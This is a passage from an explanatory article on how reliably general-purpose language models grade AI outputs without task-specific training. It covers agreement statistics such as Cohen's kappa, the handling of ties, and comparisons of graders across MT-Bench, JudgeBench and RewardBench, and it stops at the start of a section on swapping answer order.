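# Reliability of language models as graders of AI outputs without task-specific training

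## What a zero-shot grader is and how its reliability is measured

A zero-shot grader is a general-purpose language model that scores an AI system's output from written instructions, without fine-tuning on the grading task or worked examples in its prompt. Researchers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge. Developers use these graders to rank chatbots, compare translation systems, check answers against a rubric, and provide reward when training new models. Human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work poorly when many different answers would be good. A language model can grade an open-ended answer within seconds. Its reliability has to be measured empirically, and it varies with the task, the wording of the instructions, and the people whose judgement serves as the standard.

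The practice dates from 2023. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to score translated sentences from 0 to 100. GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 model produced no usable scores, and the next two sizes performed close to chance. From GPT-3.5 onwards, the averaged scores ranked translation systems in much the same order as professional annotators did. G-Eval, by Yang Liu and colleagues, applied a similar approach to other kinds of generated text that year. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). That paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, and compared GPT-4's judgments of the answers with about 3,000 human votes collected for the study.

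### What the grader reads and returns

A grader receives the task given to the AI system, the system's output, the grading criteria and sometimes a reference answer. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) divide what a grader can return into the result, an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the graded text. Agreement statistics use only the result, though many prompts have the grader write the explanation first.

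In the simplest format, the grader scores a single output, for example rating a chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two outputs and picks the better one or calls a tie. Rubric grading splits the question into criteria (a chemistry answer might have to state a certain law, then apply it), and the grader judges the output on each.

Comparing every pair of systems requires many more comparisons as systems are added, since 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Scoring each answer separately scales better but can miss small differences between answers. Scores and pairwise verdicts also don't convert cleanly into each other. Li and colleagues point out that an output scored 5 may lose head to head to one scored 4, and that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4's single scores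 and direct comparisons gave the same result in 97% of cases where neither produced a tie, and in 70% when ties were counted.

Condensed and reworded, the default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues runs like this:

> Judge impartially which of two assistants answers the user's question better. Consider helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, depth, creativity and detail. Ignore order, length and names. Explain briefly, then give a verdict: A, B, or C for a tie.

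One test question asked for the total cost of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A answered $115 and assistant B answered $295, but the correct total is $280. GPT-4, acting as the grader, correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295, called B's answer accurate and chose B. When GPT-4 was given the question alone, it answered $280, so seeing B's answer seems to have caused the addition error.

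Giving the grader a reference answer can reduce the number of wrong answers it accepts. In a test of ten math questions, each graded with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt. It failed in 6 cases when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when shown a solution it had produced earlier without seeing the two answers.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software for rubric grading that sends each criterion to the grader as a separate request, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to affect the next. The grader answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and gives a short reason. To calculate the score, the software divides the weight of the criteria met by the total positive weight, subtracts for any faults with negative weight, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

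### What "without task-specific training" leaves out

A zero-shot grader is a language model that grades outputs without being fine-tuned on ratings for the task or given graded examples in the prompt. This definition excludes models fine-tuned to act as judges. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus.

A zero-shot grader may still have had relevant training. Nearly all the models in use have had general training on preferences between answers, from people or from other AI systems, and Zheng and colleagues gave this as their reason for expecting GPT-4 to agree with humans. If the benchmark is public, a grader may also have seen the test items, or even their labels, during training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) raise that possibility about their own results in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

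People can also tune a grader's instructions. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical chatbot replies, refined its criteria to suit its grader. If someone tries several prompts and keeps the one whose grades best match the human labels, that choice gives the grader information about the task. A strict zero-shot test fixes the wording beforehand, as Rao and Callison-Burch did in their comparison of decision models with LLM judges.

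### Trained scorers

A trained scorer is a model that its developers have fitted to human or machine ratings so that it predicts them. In AI development the most familiar kind is the reward model, which learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. It reads a prompt and one answer and returns a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the recorded choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

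P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. This is equivalent to making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Reward models, as used in *JudgeBench* (2024), score each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect the result and the preferences cannot be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Neither is guaranteed when a zero-shot grader compares answers in pairs.

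Learned translation metrics and decision models are also trained scorers. A decision model returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. For a criterion that an LLM judge would answer with a verdict and an explanation, a decision model might return a probability of 0.83 for "met".

Training on the task can help a good deal where labels exist. RiceChem contains 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants graded criterion by criterion. On the held-out answers, GPT-4 reached 70.9% accuracy without examples, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.0% in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* experiments, or 80.7% with five examples in the prompt. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, reached 86.8% after fine-tuning on roughly a thousand graded answers to the same questions. Few people who need a grader will have such data.

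Zheng and colleagues saw an even larger effect in a weak model, their open Vicuna-13B. When used zero-shot with the default prompt, it gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 15% of the time, and 22.5% of its replies did not follow the required format. After training on 20,000 human votes, it was consistent in 65% of cases. Excluding ties, the trained model matched human votes 85.5% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4.

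The two kinds of scorer are less separate than their definitions suggest. A reward model may have helped train the language model that now works as a zero-shot grader, and a language model may have labelled the data for a trained scorer. For example, the training code for Perplexity's Decider, a decision model in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, takes some labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as one of the LLM judges in that study. A shared training signal could lead two scorers to make similar errors even when their outputs look completely different.

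### What a human label is

The human label is the reference verdict for an item, usually a majority or an average of several raters' judgments. When raters disagree, the label depends partly on how their judgments are combined. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, two trained raters scored each essay on a five-level scale. In the sample that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the mean of the two ratings fell exactly between levels for 46.8% of the labels, and they rounded these up. The Decider's scores were on average 0.46 levels below the rounded labels and 0.23 below the unrounded means. If they had rounded down instead, the Decider's scores would have nearly matched the labels on average.

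Disagreement also distorts comparisons between graders and people. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, yet a grader that votes A agrees with two of the three voters. Zheng and colleagues use this example to explain why agreement among humans may be understated in their best-known result. On first-turn votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. When compared with the human majority instead, GPT-4 again agreed 85% of the time and a single human agreed 90% of the time. The 90% is probably too high, since a voter's own vote would count towards the majority. Whether GPT-4 agrees with people better than they agree with each other therefore depends heavily on how the comparison is set up.

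Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators still prefer the same answer when two answers swap positions. Human evaluators failed this test on as many as 33% of pairs in complex tasks. So when a grader disagrees with a label, the grader may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the item may have no settled answer.

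### Errors that average out and errors that stay

It helps to write a grader's score on an item as the human label plus three terms:

score = label + offset + item error + noise

The offset is the same for every item and makes the grader harsh or lenient overall. The item error is specific to one answer and recurs whenever the grader scores that answer, as with a persuasive but false proof. The noise changes from run to run.

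Noise is random error, and averaging reduces it. If the noise has a standard deviation of one level, the mean over 400 independent items has an uncertainty of 0.05 levels. Adding more items does not change an offset of −0.4. Item errors largely cancel in the average when they are scattered over a large test set, but they become systematic when they cluster, for example on long answers or on one system's answers.

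Running the same grader again reduces only the noise. A second grader can catch item errors if its own errors fall on other items. When both give the same wrong verdict on the same answers, their errors are correlated, and their agreement adds little information even though it looks like confirmation. For a panel, this loss can be expressed as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent graders that would provide as much information as the panel.

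A grader can be consistent without being valid. One that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders and found a milder form of this problem in two, which were almost perfectly repeatable but markedly preferred one position. An unstable grader is unlikely to be accurate, though, and consistency carries some information about validity when the test is harder than repetition. Feng and colleagues checked thirteen models for order reversals and circular preferences, and the models ranked much the same as on two labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89.

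### Measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the grader gives the same verdict as the human label. It is easy to interpret, but a grader can score well on it without assessing the items. In HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies rated on five levels, giving every reply the same rating matches 60.0% of the labels. The three LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch ran on this dataset in their main experiment matched between 39% and 55%.

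Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Take 200 answers on which a grader and a human agree 85% of the time:

| | Both raters pass 50% | Both raters pass 80% |
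|---|---|---|
| Both say pass | 85 | 145 |
| Both say fail | 85 | 25 |
| Only the grader says pass | 15 | 15 |
| Only the human says pass | 15 | 15 |
| Exact agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness, since the grader catches only 25 of the 40 answers that the human failed in the lopsided case, compared with 85 of 100 in the balanced case. The grader that always picks the first answer scores 50% exact agreement and a kappa of 0 if the better answer comes first half the time. If a carelessly built test set always puts the better answer first, that grader scores 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

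The treatment of ties matters as much as the choice of statistic. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human voters excludes comparisons that either one called a tie, and those in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Including them lowers agreement to 66%. Guessing would give 50% agreement with two options and 33% with three. Correcting for chance at those rates turns the 85% into 0.70 and the 66% into 0.49.

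On ordered scales, plain kappa treats a miss by one level like a miss by four. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the distance:

weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared difference observed) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

On a five-level scale, a miss by four levels therefore counts sixteen times as much as a miss by one. This weighting suits graders that come close to the label without matching it. In the chatbot test in *Autorubric*, which had four criteria on ordered scales, Gemini 3 Flash chose the exact level on only 38% to 58% of items but came within one level on 85% to 93%. For naturalness, one of the four criteria, the weighted kappa was 0.72.

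A grader can have a high weighted kappa and still be plainly biased. For example, if essay labels are spread evenly over levels 2 to 5 and a grader scores every essay exactly one level too low, exact agreement is zero. The observed squared difference is 1 and the value expected by chance is 3.5, so the weighted kappa is 0.71. A rank correlation such as Spearman's, which depends only on order, is 1. The bias shows up in the offset, the grader's average score minus the average label, which is −1 here. Adding one level to every score would correct this grader completely, but a user could not know that from an agreement figure alone.

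In practice, offsets can be lenient or harsh. In the chatbot test of *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash was lenient by 0.17 on an overall score from 0 to 1, though the labels were synthetic. A few months later, the same two researchers found three newer LLM judges harsher than human raters on six of seven test sets with ordered scales. A correction worked out on one task may therefore make scores less accurate on another.

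The rater reference measures how well one human rater matches the others on the same items, which gives a baseline for judging a grader's agreement with humans. Rao and Callison-Burch scored each rater against the rounded mean of the rest and found exact agreement between 51.4% on the learner essays and 72.6% on one set of dialogue replies. A grader with 55% agreement would compare well with the human raters on the essays but poorly on those replies. A grader can exceed the reference because it is compared with the mean of all the raters, which is a steadier target than the mean of all but one.

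Agreeing with human labels more often than human raters agree with one another is weaker evidence of a judge's reliability than it seems. On answers to questions from the ELI5 forum, the raters matched one another 55.4% of the time, and the three LLM judges matched the labels 65% to 72% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the labels 68.1% of the time.

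### Twenty tasks compared

By 2024 the evidence on LLM judges was mixed, and most of it came from a few datasets. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gathered 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-judged items, covering subjects including grammar, toxicity, translation and medical safety. They had 11 language models judge the items, using the human annotators' original instructions where available. GPT-4o agreed best with the human judgments on average, with a kappa of 0.28 on tasks with fixed categories and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded scales.

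Agreement varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 for judging which of two replies followed an instruction, and −0.24 on one set of judgements about the safety of conversations. Differences in how hard the tasks are for humans explain only part of this variation. On the categorical judgements of one dialogue dataset, single raters agreed with the pooled human verdict at 0.58 and GPT-4o at 0.05, whereas on summaries checked for factual consistency the figures were 0.74 and 0.72. On graded scales, all the models agreed more with non-expert annotators than with experts. They also agreed more with people about human writing than about machine-generated text, which is what most graders have to judge.

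These models date from 2024. Later ones are stronger, but their reliability is still uneven across tasks. In the September 2026 comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the average weighted kappa between machine graders and human labels ranged from 0.18 on learner essays to 0.53 on dialogue replies. Bavaresco and colleagues advise checking a grader against human judgements of the specific task before relying on it. They add that even a good result may mislead, because similar biases can lead people and models to agree.

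## Chat answers: 21 graders compared with human votes and answer keys

Bavaresco and colleagues compared graders across 20 tasks in which subject, scale and raters all varied together. Norman and colleagues used a single task, choosing the better of two chat answers, and varied the source of the labels. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 models on three public benchmarks, using one pairwise prompt and switching off the models' built-in reasoning as far as each provider allowed. They report nine providers in their abstract but name ten in their model list. The models came out between April 2024 (Mixtral 8x22B) and March 2026.

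### Where the labels come from

The human preferences come from MT-Bench, for which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models in 2023. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 of these comparisons, with A, B and tie as the possible labels. The public release holds 3,355 labelled comparisons, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), but many are repeat votes on the same pair of answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) counted about 2,400 distinct pairs, of which only 761 have ratings from two or more people, so the human label for most pairs is at most one person's vote.

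*JudgeBench* uses answer keys to build pairs of one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o answered exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems several times each, and the pairs come from questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Because one model wrote both answers in a pair, style gives little indication of which is right. The 350 pairs consist of 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. The method puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a grader, because every pair comes from a question it sometimes gets wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 64.3% of these pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of the pairs in a second set built from its own answers.

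RewardBench gathers pairs of answers from older datasets on chat, safety and reasoning, including MT-Bench. Each pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Norman and colleagues tested graders on 2,981 of these pairs. They shuffled the order within each pair because the standard loading script always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct verdict would always be "A" and kappa would be zero however good the grader was. Some pairs may not test graders much, because the models may have seen them in training. The JudgeBench team suspected this after finding that reward models scored up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and coding sets.

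### How the rankings change

The table gives Cohen's kappa for ten of the 21 graders, with each grader's rank in brackets.

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
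| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

All 21 graders fall between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench and between 0.271 and 0.875 on JudgeBench, a range about four and a half times as wide.

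A user choosing between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, would see little difference on MT-Bench. Excluding ties, Gemini matched the benchmark's label 84.9% of the time and Llama 84.1%. On JudgeBench, Gemini scored 96.4% and Llama 66.4%, a gap of 30 points.

Llama drops 15 places in rank, from 5th to 20th. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14, and the discussion puts Llama 19th on JudgeBench. Both figures fit a list of 20 models without Claude Sonnet 4, which other passages also leave out. The same omission affects the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stay in the top three on every benchmark. In the full table, Opus is fourth on RewardBench, so only Gemini stays in the top three throughout.

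Between 5th and 15th place on MT-Bench, kappa falls by only 0.03, which is about the margin of sampling error for a single grader on 2,391 items, so the exact number of places matters little. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals. On JudgeBench, with 350 pairs, the margin is nearer 0.10. Llama's 20th place there is hard to tell from 16th, but its distance from the top is far too large to be due to chance.

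The ranking of graders on MT-Bench also differs most from the other two. Calculated from the published ranks, the Spearman correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89, while MT-Bench correlates at only about 0.50 with either. Successive OpenAI models barely improve on MT-Bench, where kappa is 0.451 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and 0.457 for GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, kappa for the same three models rises from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606.

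The ranking changes again in other tests against human ratings. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) ranked 54 graders by how well their scores correlated with people's. Mixtral 8x22B came second, although it had finished between 19th and 21st on all three of Norman and colleagues' benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came tenth. The top ten were again close, with correlations of 0.880 in first place and 0.860 in tenth.

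### Ties and the gap between agreement and kappa

The study's main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. The arithmetic does not support Norman and colleagues' claim that chance agreement explains the gap.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common labels, that agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The paper's explanation assumes three equally common labels, with chance agreement of one third, and states that agreement between 0.80 and 0.85 then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The correct range under that assumption is 0.70 to 0.78. Chance correction alone would reduce 0.849 to 0.511 only if chance agreement were 0.69. With two labels, one would have to account for about 81% of the verdicts, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

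The likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different items. A note to the full results defines raw agreement as excluding ties, while the label set for MT-Bench includes them, and kappa appears to have been calculated on all three labels. These invented counts for 200 comparisons show the effect:

| | Human: A | Human: B | Human: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: A | 58 | 10 | 14 |
| Grader: B | 10 | 58 | 14 |
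| Grader: tie | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Both pick a winner in 136 of the 200 comparisons, and they agree on 116 of those, or 85%. Over all 200, including ties, they agree on 134, or 67%, and kappa is 0.49. Dropping the ties accounts for half of the 37-point gap between 85% and 0.49.

If chance agreement is one third, Gemini's kappa implies a three-way agreement of 67%. GPT-4 reached 66% in 2023 when Zheng and colleagues counted ties. On JudgeBench, Gemini has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). JudgeBench's labels contain no ties, but a grader can still answer "tie". The split between the two measures can easily happen if Gemini gave that answer more often, because raw agreement ignores ties and kappa counts them as misses.

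Norman and colleagues also find that the average gap between agreement and kappa shrinks to 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. They attribute this to imbalanced two-way labels, but imbalance would widen the gap. With two balanced labels, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so the gap equals the error rate. The average error rates, 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, account for most of both gaps. Their advice to report kappa still holds, provided that agreement and kappa are calculated on the same items.

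In a second dataset, agreement depended heavily on whether ties were counted. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), people called a tie in about 40% of comparisons, while the graders did so in 13% to 47%. Agreement was low when a tie was one of three possible labels, and rose to between 72% and 78% when both the people and the grader picked a winner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and found that ties were most common between closely matched models. Dropping ties therefore removes the hardest cases, so an agreement figure without them is a best case.

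### Why human votes limit the score

Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper reported that GPT-4 agrees with people "over 80%" of the time, which became the standard argument for using LLM judges. The first-turn figure is 85%, but it leaves out ties and so rests on only 859 of 1,343 votes. On the same kind of measure, the 21 graders of 2026 score between 79% and 85%, so the best of them do no better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

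Disagreement among the human voters explains much of this standstill. If 80% of people prefer answer A, a grader that chooses A is making the best possible choice but will match a randomly chosen voter only 80% of the time. On MT-Bench, two voters agreed with each other 81% of the time on the first turn, excluding ties, which gives an estimate of the highest score a grader could reach. If people split in the same proportion on every comparison, about 89% of them must be on the majority side each time, so an ideal grader would score 89%. If they all agreed on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, an ideal grader would score only 81%. The true limit lies between these figures, and the best graders already score 85%.

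The results are similar when agreement is corrected for chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement among the human raters of MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for missing ratings, and got 0.478. The 21 graders' alphas against the human labels range from 0.358 to 0.506, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 exceed the human figure. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers only the pairs with several raters and treats a tie as halfway between A and B.

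Some of the disagreement may also be human error. When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's judgment. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%, so many of the votes were not firm. GPT-4's verdicts were not necessarily better, though, because a persuasive explanation can sway people whether or not it is right.

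The choice of chatbots probably narrows the spread of graders' scores further. GPT-4's agreement with voters rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. Graders score alike on lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, because almost all of them can spot the better answer, and on near-ties because none can reliably predict the vote. Difficult comparisons with a definite answer separate strong graders from weak ones, and JudgeBench contains only those.

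A grader's score against an answer key is limited only by the accuracy of the key, so scores of 96% are possible. The JudgeBench team found that their automatic checker rejected some correct solutions over formatting, so they had GPT-4o-mini check each solution too and discarded those on which the two disagreed. But the test is narrower, because an answer key cannot show which of two correct replies a user would find clearer or more helpful. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a grader on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

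### Solving a problem and grading it

In the original JudgeBench experiments, models graded the pairs of answers about as accurately as they solved the underlying problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems and graded 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and graded 56.6%. A grader that can solve a problem can compare both answers with its own result. Otherwise it must judge by how convincing each answer looks, which helps little when GPT-4o wrote both.

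The overall results differ by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but graded only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. In maths, GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the problems but graded 75.0% of the pairs correctly. The JudgeBench team suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to spot than faults in code. A program may look correct but fail on a single unusual input.

The two percentages are not quite on the same scale. Grading offers only two candidates, which helps a guesser, but JudgeBench shows each pair in both orders and marks contradictory verdicts as wrong. A grader that guessed at random each time would score 25%, well below the 50% that the team use as their guessing baseline. This stricter rule may partly explain why GPT-4o scored 56.6% on JudgeBench and 66.7% in Norman and colleagues' test, where the raw figure also leaves out ties.

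*S2J* (2025) found that stronger problem solvers were better graders, and that models with similar solving ability graded about equally well. Yet the models often misjudged answers to problems they could solve. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with the price of the books.

Giving a grader more time to reason helps. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench with reasoning set to low and 80.9% with it set to high. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off to keep the models comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict, so some of their graders might do better in ordinary use. The two leaders have little room left to improve on this benchmark, though.

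### Which single verdicts to trust

Average accuracy is a poor guide to the reliability of any one verdict, because errors are concentrated in certain items. In one task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders with the basic prompt were right on 98.1% of the items classed as "nearly agree" and 61.8% of those classed as "ambiguous". The ambiguous items accounted for 359 of the graders' 406 errors. A user who could recognise ambiguous items in advance would know which verdicts to check.

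Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to do this without human labels. Their method, SCUR, estimates the risk that the majority verdict of several graders is wrong. It begins with the probability that each grader assigns to answer A, and fits a model in which the log-odds of that probability depend on four things:

log-odds of A = (grader's responsiveness × item's preference) + grader's leaning + effect of conditions + noise

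The conditions include answer order and rubric wording. For each grader and item, the method estimates the preference on that item using only the other graders, then predicts what that grader should have answered.

Three warning signs follow from the model. The predicted preference may be close to even. A grader's stated probability may be uncertain, or may clash with what the others imply. And the prediction may shift when the order or rubric changes. SCUR converts each sign into a percentile, z, relative to a set of unlabelled items, and combines them:

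risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

On one item from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, three of five graders chose the wrong answer. The item's three warning signs had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a combined risk of 0.794. None was extreme, but together they marked the item for human review.

On Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict of 17 graders differed from the human vote in 34.3% of cases. In the half of the items that SCUR rated safest, it differed in 19.5%. When items were ranked only by how divided the graders were, it differed in 25.2% of the safest half. SCUR worked better on questions with an answer key. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the error rate was 23.0% overall and 6.2% in the safest half. Some of the remaining disagreement on Chatbot Arena is probably unavoidable, for the same reason that scores on MT-Bench stall.

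So users can partly tell which verdicts to trust. SCUR ranks items by risk but does not give the probability that a particular verdict is wrong, and a fifth of the preference verdicts it ranked safest still went against the human vote. SCUR also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which most providers in Norman and colleagues' study do not expose.

Graders can all agree and still differ from the human vote. On one Chatbot Arena item, all the graders chose A and the human voter chose B. A measure based on how divided the graders' votes were would have given that verdict the lowest possible risk. SCUR gave it a risk of 0.967 because the graders' preference was unusually sensitive to a change in the conditions.

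## Repeated runs, answer order, length and formatting

A grade should stay the same when someone repeats the request, swaps the order of the two answers or adds a blank line between paragraphs. Researchers can test this without human labels by doing one of these and counting how many grades change. Consistent grades may still be wrong, but when a grader gives contradictory verdicts on the same two answers, at least one of them must be wrong.

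### Repeating the same request

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with the same prompt and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, agreement between a model's own runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

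*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality, repeating each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's own most common verdict on that pair. The median pair's rate was lower, at 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, because a few pairs caused most of the instability. Each grader's rate exceeded 20% on eight pairs. On the worst pair, the most common of the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie) came up in 44% of runs.

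A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. A majority vote over three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and over 11 runs 95%. The figure of 11 is an average that fits few actual pairs. On the stable ones, three runs were enough for 95%. On the 15 unstable pairs, 15 runs reached only 90%, and 50 runs still fell short of 95%. (The abstract gives 15 runs as enough for 95% on these pairs, but the results table gives that number for 90%.)

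The arithmetic of voting explains the difference. Suppose a grader has two possible verdicts and gives the more common one with probability p, independently each time. The majority of K runs, with K odd, then gives that verdict with probability

P = Σ C(K, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (K + 1)/2 to K

If a grader gives its more frequent verdict with probability p = 0.9 on each run, the majority of three runs matches that verdict 97% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs nearly 100%. With p = 0.6, the figures are 65% for three runs, 75% for 11 and 93% for 51. On such a pair, the 60–40 split is more informative than the majority verdict because it shows that the grader can barely separate the answers. All these percentages measure agreement with the grader's own more frequent verdict, so a high percentage is not evidence that the grader agrees with people.

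At a temperature of 0, a model always takes the most probable word, which should make every run identical. In Yagubyan's test, this setting cut the rate of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing at the time.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this leftover noise in four newer graders. Each judged 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, ten times at temperature 0. Two runs of the same grader disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This measure gives higher figures than Yagubyan's. For example, a grader that gives its rarer verdict 10% of the time scores 10% on Yagubyan's measure and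 18% on Ayyagari's (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

Most of this noise cancels out when a benchmark adds up hundreds of verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top three and top five in all ten runs, although the top groups chosen by the two noisier Sonnet graders changed in about half of the run-to-run comparisons. The limited number of prompts matters more than this noise. Ayyagari estimated that six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate, and that a perfectly repeatable grader would leave just as many unresolved. The choice of grader also matters. Of 15 expected orderings between models, 12 held in every Gemini run but only eight held for every grader.

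Small models can give very repeatable scores and still grade badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave identical scores in all three runs on 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and were 23 and 10 points too high on average.

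### Swapping the answers

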